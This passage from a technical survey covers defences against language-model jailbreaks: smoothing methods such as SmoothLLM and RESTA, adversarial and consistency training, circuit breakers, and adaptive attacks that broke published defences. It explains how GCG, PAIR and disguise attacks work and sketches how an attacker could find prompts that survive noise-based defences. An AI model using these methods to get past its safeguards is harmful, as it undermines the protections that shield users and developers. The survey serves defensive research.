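| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 19.7% → 16.1% | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 7.4% → 1.9% | 62.8% → 15.7% | 91% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 45.5% → 44.5% | 37.1% → 33.4% | 82% → 79% |

The method clearly helped Qwen and barely helped the larger Llama model. The obvious explanation is the choice of $\lambda$, which put the final Llama-3.1 model only a tenth of the way from the old weights to the new ones. Using more of the new weights would have lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA too much. For that model at least, noise training conflicted with general ability, and the good capability scores partly reflect how Gu and colleagues chose $\lambda$.

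Two measurement problems make the safety gains less certain. The automated judge agreed with people on only 79% of a sample of 100 answers. Gu and colleagues also didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests. All the training targets were safe answers to harmful requests, so the model may have learned to refuse more often in general, and testing it on maths problems wouldn't reveal that.

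### Correcting the average shift

Zhou and colleagues looked for a cheaper remedy than retraining. They noticed that noise with an average of zero can still change a network component's average output. Many components pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. If such a component receives 0, and noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, its output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average output rises from 0 to 0.5. For a component $M$, they call this shift the perturbation-induced bias:

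$$\text{bias}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[M(x+\delta)\big]-M(x)$$

The method uses pairs of clean and noisy prompts to estimate how much noise shifts a component's output, then subtracts that shift. The simple version subtracts a constant, and the flexible version subtracts a linear function of the component's input. The flexible version doesn't require correct answers for the prompts and adds almost nothing to the running time.

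They tested it on nine classification tasks with the base versions of three models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They included a task only if noise lowered the model's accuracy by more than 1%. In the table, "format" noise changes the prompt's template, and "text" noise changes the text itself. The table shows the flexible version's results, averaged over tasks.

| Noise | Model | Accuracy lost to noise | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
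|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 20% | −5% |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 17% | 68% | −4% |
| Format | Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 93% | −3% |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 66% | −16% |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 27% | 51% | −13% |
| Text | Qwen-3-8B | 3% | 55% | −1% |

The correction usually recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it reduced accuracy on clean prompts. For Llama with text noise, accuracy rose by roughly 14% on noisy prompts and fell by 16% on clean ones, so the correction would help overall only if more than half of the prompts were noisy. Zhou and colleagues could adjust this trade-off with an extra penalty in the fitting.

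The correction also failed in some cases. Llama's results with format noise varied so much that the correction must have lowered accuracy on noisy prompts even further on some tasks. On one yes-or-no task, it lowered Olmo's accuracy by 9.6 points on clean prompts and 1.3 points on noisy ones. No useful setting was found for the constant version in four of the six combinations of model and noise on that task. A constant can't help when noise pushes the two classes towards each other, because any shift that moves one class away from the boundary moves the other closer. In a preliminary test on GSM8K, correcting an early layer of Qwen recovered over 60% of the accuracy lost to typos, but correcting layer 32 increased that loss by about 80%.

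These experiments measured task accuracy, not refusals. Noise might similarly shift a model towards complying with harmful requests, but subtracting that shift could make the model more likely to refuse some harmless ones.

Zhou and colleagues also cite a discouraging result for ordinary noise training, from a 2025 study in which Seleznyov and colleagues compared several methods on 52 tasks. One method was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It did not consistently make models more robust to changes in format, even with varied prompts in the training data. Zhou and colleagues had more success when they used LoRA to train on clean and noisy examples of the task at hand, with the correct answers. This kind of training may therefore work better for one known task than across many.

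### A worst-case guarantee from average behaviour

Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. It turns good average behaviour under noise into a guarantee against every small attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

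Suppose there are two classes, and the ordinary classifier labels noisy copies of $x$ correctly with probability $p > 1/2$. An attacker moves the picture by $\delta$, so the noisy copies scatter around $x+\delta$ instead. The vote stays correct as long as the classifier labels more than half of the new copies correctly.

The proof assumes nothing about where the classifier's errors lie, so it has to allow for the most damaging arrangement. Moving the picture makes some points more likely to occur as noisy copies, and the increase is greatest for the points furthest in the direction of $\delta$. In the worst case, all the errors are there, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. They make up a share $1-p$ of the original copies, which puts the boundary at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attack brings the picture closer to the boundary by the length of $\delta$,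 and the share of correct labels becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when

$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. After an attack of length 0.5, the classifier would still label at least 63% of the noisy copies correctly.

The radius has the same formula as the distance to an error in the half-space case. That distance was an estimate that depended on a flat boundary, but the radius holds for a boundary of any shape because a flat one is the worst case. This result applies only to the vote, and the ordinary classifier may still make errors much closer to the picture.

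The method needs a classifier trained on noisy pictures, because a typical noisy copy of an ImageNet picture at $\sigma=0.25$ is about 97 away from the original and looks unlike anything in a clean training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the ordinary classifier on pictures with the same amount of noise. The resulting system labelled 67% of clean pictures correctly. For 49% of pictures, it was correct and provably stayed correct under any attack shorter than 0.5. To guarantee this for attacks shorter than 3, they needed four times as much noise, and the two figures fell to 44% and 12%.

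It also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 2.5σ with 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 certify 3.8σ. Predicting a label without certifying it took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

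### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to chatbots in *SmoothLLM*. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, often ten, and randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and an automated judge labels each answer harmful or safe. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

The defence exploits the fragility of the suffixes from GCG, the attack that searches for a string of odd characters to append to a request. On two older open-weight models, changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2.

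The vote amplifies whatever happens on most copies. With ten copies, harmful answers win only if at least six copies produce them. If each copy has a 5% chance of a harmful answer, harmful answers win about three times in a million. But if the chance is 70%, they win 85% of the time, so the vote makes an attack that usually works despite the noise even more reliable.

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning it fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At $q=10\%$, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters in each copy, about nine of them in the suffix. If $k=5$, about 99% of the copies are safe, and a majority of ten copies will practically never be harmful.

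SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier, and their guarantee covers every attack within a radius. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks already known to be fragile, and an attacker can look for less fragile ones. A guarantee against a small number of edited characters wouldn't help much either, since the attacker wrote more than half of the average prompt.

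The defence also assumes that the judge is reliable, but a perfect judge could block harmful answers without noise or a vote. Running ten copies takes ten times as much computation, although two copies were enough to cut GCG's success on Llama 2 from 52% to about 3%. Typos also make ordinary questions harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

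### RESTA and attacks that survive noise

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) describes RESTA, a defence that aims to disrupt an attack without garbling the request. RESTA adds noise to the embeddings of the user's text instead of changing its characters. In one version, the noise changes each embedding's length but not its direction, which may carry much of the meaning. The model processes ten noisy copies in parallel and picks each new token by a vote across them.

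The vote stops after 20 tokens, and the model writes the rest from the clean prompt. This relies on the observation that answers beginning with a refusal usually continue as refusals. Stopping early also saves computation. For a 400-token answer, the model generates 580 tokens in total, compared with about 4,000 for ten full answers. RESTA needs no judge, but it requires access to the model's embeddings and provides no robustness certificate.

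The table compares the two defences on Vicuna-13B. The random-search attack combines a handwritten template with a suffix.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% | 7% | 2% |
| PAIR | 84% | 66% | 30% |
| Random search | 96% | 68% | 44% |

*Attack success rates*

Both defences nearly stopped GCG but were much less effective against the other two attacks. PAIR's ordinary-language prompts and a handwritten template both still make sense after a few typos, which would explain why these attacks still work. The 68% comes from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attacks and defences. Robey and colleagues had reported a success rate close to zero for random search, but on a different set of requests. They also found that SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna, a larger reduction than in the table.

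SmoothLLM also harmed ordinary answers more than RESTA did. On AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, Vicuna's score fell from 61.5% to 27.8% with SmoothLLM. With RESTA it fell to 50.3% at the settings used for GCG and PAIR, and to 59.2% at the one used for random search. But this comparison favours RESTA, because Hase and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with its default settings and reported RESTA with different kinds and strengths of noise for different attacks, whereas a developer has to choose one setting before knowing which attack will come.

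*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also found that character changes protect only moderately against PAIR and can make ordinary prompts unintelligible. It proposes transformations that preserve the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases. These require another language model, which takes extra computation and might also be attacked.

None of the three attacks in the table was designed to beat a smoothing defence. Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive version of GCG, which optimized its suffixes against an approximation of SmoothLLM, and it was no more successful than the ordinary version. But they adapted only GCG, the most fragile of the three attacks. Hase and colleagues used ready-made prompts and tested no adaptive attack on RESTA. An attacker who knew about the defence could add similar noise to copies of each candidate prompt, test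 them on an open-weight model, and keep the prompts that still worked on most copies.

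## Training against worst-case prompts

The random changes used in noise training seldom produce the prompts that an attacker would look for. In adversarial training, a program searches for the version of each prompt that elicits the worst response from the current model, and the developer trains the model to respond correctly to that version. This reduces worst-case risk directly, but only to the extent that the search finds the worst case.

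### The min-max objective

The method comes from image classification, where researchers write it as one optimization inside another. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, apply the same formula to language models. With $G$ for the perturbation set and $\theta$ for the model's weights, it is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{g\in G}\ \ell(h_\theta(g(x)),y)\Big]$$

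The expression after the minimum sign is the worst-case risk, where noise training has the average-case risk. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a training prompt $x$ and its correct behaviour $y$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search $G$ for the alteration with the highest loss.
3. Hold that alteration fixed and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on it.
4. Search again at the next step, because the new weights may have a different worst alteration.

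The model fails on 20 of the request's 100,000 versions, so a random draw finds a failing version once in 5,000 tries on average, while a good search finds one at every step.

With language models, the adversary usually wants a particular harmful answer, not just any error. Let $y$ be a refusal and $\hat y$ the harmful answer. The inner search looks for the alteration that makes $\hat y$ most likely, and the outer update then reduces

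$$-\log P_\theta(y\mid g(x))+\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid g(x))$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Developers often add a third term that rewards normal answers to ordinary prompts, because a model can minimize the first two by refusing everything.

### The injury classifier

An early test of this idea for safety had people search for the worst-case prompts. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked on a program that continues short stories. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters was meant to block any sentence in which a character was injured. The researchers treated each injury that got through as a catastrophic failure.

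The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote snippets that the classifier wrongly accepted, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then wrote more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data, removed an equal number of ordinary snippets so that later classifiers wouldn't benefit from having more data, and trained a new classifier.

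| | Baseline | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed among ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a successful attack, no tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a successful attack, with tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attacks took about twice as long, and measured performance on ordinary snippets did not change. But two misses in 2,447 are compatible with true miss rates from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a severalfold change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The low miss rate also depended on a very strict threshold, at which the classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little harm here because the generator could propose another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

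The contractors' successful attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that training had missed. These attacks tended to be borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied an earlier death. The researchers used different heuristics in their own attacks and found more blatant injuries. The worst case that a team measures therefore depends partly on who searches for it.

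### Searching over tokens

Human attackers are too slow to supply a new attack at every training step. Automated search over text is also slow, because a program has to replace whole tokens and test the results. The suffix attack GCG takes about 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, according to the *HarmBench* paper (2024).

The same paper describes R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which saves time by reusing unfinished attacks. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each step it picks eight of them, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updates the model's weights with the toward, away and ordinary-conversation terms. Every 50 steps it replaces a fifth of the pool with new prompts to keep it varied.

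The reported run had 500 steps, so it made 4,000 attack updates. Running GCG from scratch for each update would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas all of R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. However, R2D2's search is weaker. Even a prompt that stayed in the pool for the entire run would get only about 110 rounds of GCG on average, compared with 500 in a full attack, and the model would keep changing during those rounds.

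### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the token search by attacking the embeddings. The attack can move each token's embedding a small distance, 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Because embeddings are continuous, a single backward pass through the network gives the direction in which the harmful answer becomes more likely. Each attack takes ten small steps in such directions.

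Each attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five rounds of GCG. By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, R2D2's full training run took at least 299 times as many passes as theirs. That ratio assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, although *HarmBench* reports 500. Counting passes also exaggerates the difference in GPU time, because a GPU can process many of GCG's candidates at once. The method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

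Training on perturbed embeddings made all five models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested more robust on average to GCG and two other text attacks. This wasn't obvious in advance, because most of the perturbed embeddings correspond to no text, and an attacker who adds a suffix or rewrites the request moves far beyond the distance permitted in training. Fine-tuning one of the models in the same way but without the embedding attacks gave no such gain, so the gain depended on the attacks. In one set of Gemma models, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of only four models.

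Protection varied across attacks and models. PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request, still often succeeded against two of the models. One version of Phi-3 resisted every attack, but the test had only 40 requests, so the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7%.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It proves that, for a simplified linear transformer, an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original input falls as the radius of the embedding attacks used in training grows. Whether full-size chatbots behave the same way has to be tested.

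Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Split the model into its first layers, $a_\theta$, which turn a prompt into hidden activations, and the remaining layers, $b_\theta$, which turn those activations into an answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(b_\theta(a_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

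The method is meant to defend against attacks that the developer hasn't thought of, although no ordinary attacker can edit activations. Hidden activations represent a prompt more abstractly than its tokens do, so a harmful request may produce similar activations however it is disguised. Training against those activations might protect the model from all the disguises, even if the developer has seen none of them.

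The argument has gaps. Some perturbed activations can't arise from any prompt, so part of the training may prepare the model for cases that can't occur. Real attacks may also push activations further than $\epsilon$ or change layers that weren't perturbed in training, and the developer has to choose $\epsilon$ and the layers by trial and error.

Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on inputs and with random latent noise of the same size. On image classification, latent attacks gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack absent from training. The advantage was much smaller on Redwood's injury data, where the input attacks altered embeddings. Latent training improved the summary measure of the trade-off between clean performance and robustness by only about 1% more than embedding attacks did, and it didn't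 beat random noise at every point. In some language model experiments, both kinds of adversarial training made a planted backdoor stronger when the training data didn't include its trigger.

Casper's adversary tries to cause any error, while Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary aims for a specific harmful answer and perturbs four layers at once. Training Llama-3-8B against both this adversary and embedding attacks cut PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 3.3% and GCG's from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone cut GCG's to 3.9% but raised PAIR's to 14.3%. These rates may all be too high, since in some cases most of the answers the automated judge flagged may have been harmless. The researchers still found ways to get harmful answers from the trained model by hand.

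### Training without an inner search

In consistency training, the developer pairs a plain harmful request with a version that uses an existing disguise, such as a role-play scenario, and trains the model to treat the disguised version like the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, kept between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. They used the model's own refusal as the target answer for the disguised version.

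On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, though the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Another version, which matched the model's activations on the two prompts instead of its answers, caused little or no extra over-refusal but stopped far fewer attacks. Its attack success rate averaged 38.1% across two test sets, compared with 5.7% for matching answers.

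Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed where the training answers come from. The model being trained writes its own answer to the disguised prompt $\tilde x$. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt $x$, then scores each token $y_t$ of that answer, and training reduces the average difference

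$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. If the model starts to comply, the frozen copy assigns those tokens very low probability, because it would have refused the plain request. The model therefore gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes, whereas fixed target answers only provide refusals to imitate.

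Han and colleagues trained three models on only 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Training on fixed target answers and the on-policy method performed almost equally against fixed disguises, so the researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on 97% of requests without a defence, 5% on average with fixed target answers, and close to zero with the on-policy method. Fixed answers also reduced one model, gpt-oss-20b, to single-digit accuracy on three general tests, whereas the on-policy version kept much more of its ability. The on-policy method requires the model to write new answers throughout training, and it works only if the original model already refuses the plain request.

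Circuit breakers train a model without searching for attacks or specifying a target answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, collect texts in which a model gives harmful answers and record the original model's activations on them. They then train the model so that its new activations on the same texts are at right angles to the old ones. A second loss keeps activations on harmless conversations and some refusals close to their original values. If an attacker gets past the refusal and the model starts a harmful answer, the changed activations should make it produce a refusal or incoherent text instead. The developer doesn't need examples of attacks, because the set of harmful answers is easier to cover than the set of prompts that might elicit them.

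| Method | What training alters | Inner search | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | tokens in a suffix | five rounds of GCG per update | 2,570 passes per attack |
| Embedding attacks | each token's embedding | about ten gradient steps | 20 passes per attack |
| Latent adversarial training | hidden activations | gradient steps | about 9 times refusal training, when combined with embedding attacks |
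| Consistency training | the whole prompt, through ready-made disguises | none | one set of answers, then fine-tuning |
| On-policy consistency training | the whole prompt, through ready-made disguises | none | new answers and scoring at every step |
| Circuit breakers | the model's activations on harmful text | none | fine-tuning plus passes through the original model |

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares latent adversarial training and circuit breakers with its own defence on four models. Latent adversarial training gave more safety than the paper's defence on three models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, it gave about the same safety but reduced usefulness noticeably more. Circuit breakers did badly because the fluency of their answers fell almost to zero on three models. However, the paper measured fluency on answers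 to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are partly meant to produce incoherent text, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

R2D2 works very well against GCG, the attack used in its training loop. *HarmBench* found that GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B and 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. Zou and colleagues tested the R2D2 model on a wider range of attacks.

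| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG suffixes | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| PAIR rewriting | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP, a related rewriting attack | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |

*Attack success rates for models based on Mistral 7B*

PAIR succeeded almost eight times as often as GCG against R2D2. The first column isn't a true "before" measurement, because R2D2 started from a version of Mistral without instruction training, but this doesn't affect the comparison within the R2D2 column. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused a harmful request phrased as a command but could answer it when the user asked politely. The training requests were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to react to their grammar.

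Training against one attack gives some protection against similar attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier theory and experiments in which training on short suffixes protected against much longer ones, up to a length that grew as the square of the training length. It also describes MixAT, which adds some token attacks to embedding attacks at a similar running time. *HarmBench* had suggested a similar mixture because R2D2 improved least against attacks unlike GCG.

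Larger models may generalize better, but size alone has not reliably made models more robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of size mostly in classifiers, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as detecting spam. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam some larger models did worse than smaller ones. *HarmBench* likewise found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

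Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, adding 200 new GCG attacks each time. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Models of every size were also better protected against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. When the attacker put the adversarial string near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones lost much of it. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

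They also compared how much computation the attacker and defender need. For a model of fixed size, when the developer doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep a 2% success rate. The attacker therefore gains an advantage if both sides keep doubling their computation. Larger models shifted the advantage towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacks would eventually need more computation than defence. This prediction extrapolates from experiments with classifiers and suffix attacks, and chatbots face many other kinds of attack.

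### Published defences under adaptive attack

Most of these results come from attacks that already existed when the researchers built the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence before attacking it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed changes, and a competition with over 500 human participants. Each automated method repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the model's responses and uses the scores to choose the next prompts. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge don't explain the results.

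Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the 12 had trained the model on examples of attacks or harmful behaviour:

- Circuit breakers failed on every HarmBench request in the test.
- StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes, also failed in every case.
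- MetaSecAlign, another defence against hidden instructions, went from a 2% success rate under fixed attacks to 96%.

The other nine defenses relied on special prompts, separate filters or secret checks. The most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together succeeded 100% of the time.

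Nasr and colleagues blame the defences' failure on training against attacks prepared in advance. Research on images had already found that training gave meaningful robustness only when it optimized new attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack it included. Nasr and colleagues didn't test R2D2, embedding attacks or latent adversarial training, so their results don't show how well those methods would hold up. Han and colleagues' result is a partial exception, since training on ready-made disguises gave near-complete protection against an attacker trained on the defended model. But that attacker had a fixed training budget, and the defence hasn't been tested against the full range of methods that broke the others.

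### What an imperfect search leaves open

If the inner search finds an alteration $\hat g$, its loss can only be a lower bound on the worst one:

$$\ell(h_\theta(\hat g(x)),y)\ \le\ \max_{g\in G}\ \ell(h_\theta(g(x)),y)$$

Training reduces the measured loss, but the true worst-case loss can stay as high as before. In the running example, if the search overlooked just one of the 20 failing versions, the measured loss would end at zero while the true worst-case loss was still 1. To limit the worst case, a developer would need an upper bound on the true loss, such as the one randomized smoothing provides for small changes to images.

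A model can become harder to search for failing prompts without becoming much safer. GCG makes little progress when it optimizes against the R2D2 model, which would look like success to a developer who tested only with GCG. PAIR's 59.9% success rate shows that many failing prompts remained. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, even if it fails to break it.

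The usual reply is that a defence can be worth having even if it is breakable. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker spends $c/p$ on average per success, so a tenfold reduction in $p$ makes success ten times as expensive. Some attackers will give up, and others will make so many attempts that the company running the model notices them. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But they distinguish defences that would take more computation to break than anyone has, as in cryptography, from those that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs.

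The extra effort matters more if it is large and if attackers have to repeat it often. Redwood's training raised the time a contractor needed for an attack from 13 minutes to 26, which would deter hardly anyone with a serious motive. An attacker who finds a disguise that works for many requests can also publish it, and others can then use it without repeating the work until the developer responds. Attacking a larger model takes more computation partly because each query does, and Ehghaghi and colleagues found that this extra computation doesn't necessarily come with an equivalent gain in robustness.

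## Whether the two kinds of robustness transfer or trade off

A model that withstands every alteration in a perturbation set also withstands random alterations from that set, but a model that withstands nearly all the random ones may still fail on one that an attacker chose. In practice, no training method brings worst-case risk down to zero, and users' noise often falls outside the set the developer had in mind. Only experiments can show how much training against attacks helps a model handle typos, or how much training on typos protects it against attacks.

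In most of these experiments, researchers train copies of one model in different ways and test each copy on several kinds of perturbation. Adversarial training has usually improved robustness to random noise as well, while noise training has helped much less against attacks. Neither has helped reliably with natural variation.

### Noise training and adversarial training on images

The earliest evidence comes from image classifiers. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained on PGD attacks. On average, both kinds of training raised the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified and increased the distance from an image to the nearest error, as the half-space formula would suggest. Noise training raised the noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

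They also used the link between the two measures to check some published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had made errors harder for an attack to find without removing them. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test would have raised suspicion early.

The two trained networks did less well on images altered in ways other than noise and small attacks. On a benchmark of 15 simulated corruptions, each at five levels of severity, both beat the ordinary network on average. Noise training helped more with various kinds of noise, and adversarial training helped more with blur. But both networks did much worse than the ordinary one on fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary one 85.7%. Robustness to noise could also be lost after a slight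 further change to the image. A noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on pictures with severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate when the noisy pictures had also gone through JPEG compression, which makes a barely visible difference.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed an explanation for the losses. Any picture is a sum of coarse patterns, such as a gradual change from light to dark, and fine ones, such as grain. Photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns, while Gaussian noise contains coarse and fine patterns equally, so it mainly obscures fine detail. A network trained on noise or attacks learns to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns, which fog and low contrast alter. To test this, they added noise that contained only the coarsest patterns. The ordinary network made less than half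 as many errors as either the noise-trained or the attack-trained network. With fine-grained noise, the order reversed.

Training on noise that resembles the expected problem can make a model less robust to that problem. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. A varied mixture of image transformations, not designed for the corruptions tested, improved accuracy on nearly all of them.

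Adversarial training can also make a network more vulnerable to other attacks. Casper and colleagues trained an ImageNet network against small pixel changes and tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. At most points in most training runs, it was less robust to these than before.

### The benchmark of 222 networks

*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer on a much larger scale, with 222 image networks and seven datasets. It concluded that adversarial training generally provides probabilistic robustness too, but that training on random noise provides almost no adversarial robustness. The table gives the results for one CIFAR-10 network. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount up to the limit shown, and the last three columns give the share of noisy copies that the network still labels correctly.

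| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a strong attack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 70.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | near 0% | 99.4% | 96.2% | 85.3% |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.9% |

The adversarially trained network scores highest in all three noise columns, but each column counts only the pictures a network labels correctly without noise, and this network labels fewer of those correctly. Multiplying each score by the network's clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all noisy pictures it gets right. With noise up to 0.03, that share is about 93% for both noise-trained networks and the ordinary one, but only 84% for the adversarially trained one. With noise up to 0.08, Gaussian training still leads, 90%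 to 82%. Adversarial training matches it only at 0.12, where both get about 80% right.

Adversarial training therefore made correct answers more stable but less common, and each pass through the data took ten times as long as with noise training. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that developers may have little practical need for separate methods that target probabilistic robustness. That makes sense for developers who need protection against attacks anyway, but those who face only mild noise would do better with noise training or no special training.

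The zeros in the attack column are compatible with Ford and colleagues' finding that noise training moves errors further from the picture, because that distance can grow and still be much too short to stop an attack. If the boundary is flat and uniform noise of up to 0.03 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is about 0.04 away. An attack that may change all 3,072 values by 0.03 can move the picture by 1.66, about 40 times as far.

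### Synthetic tests and natural variation

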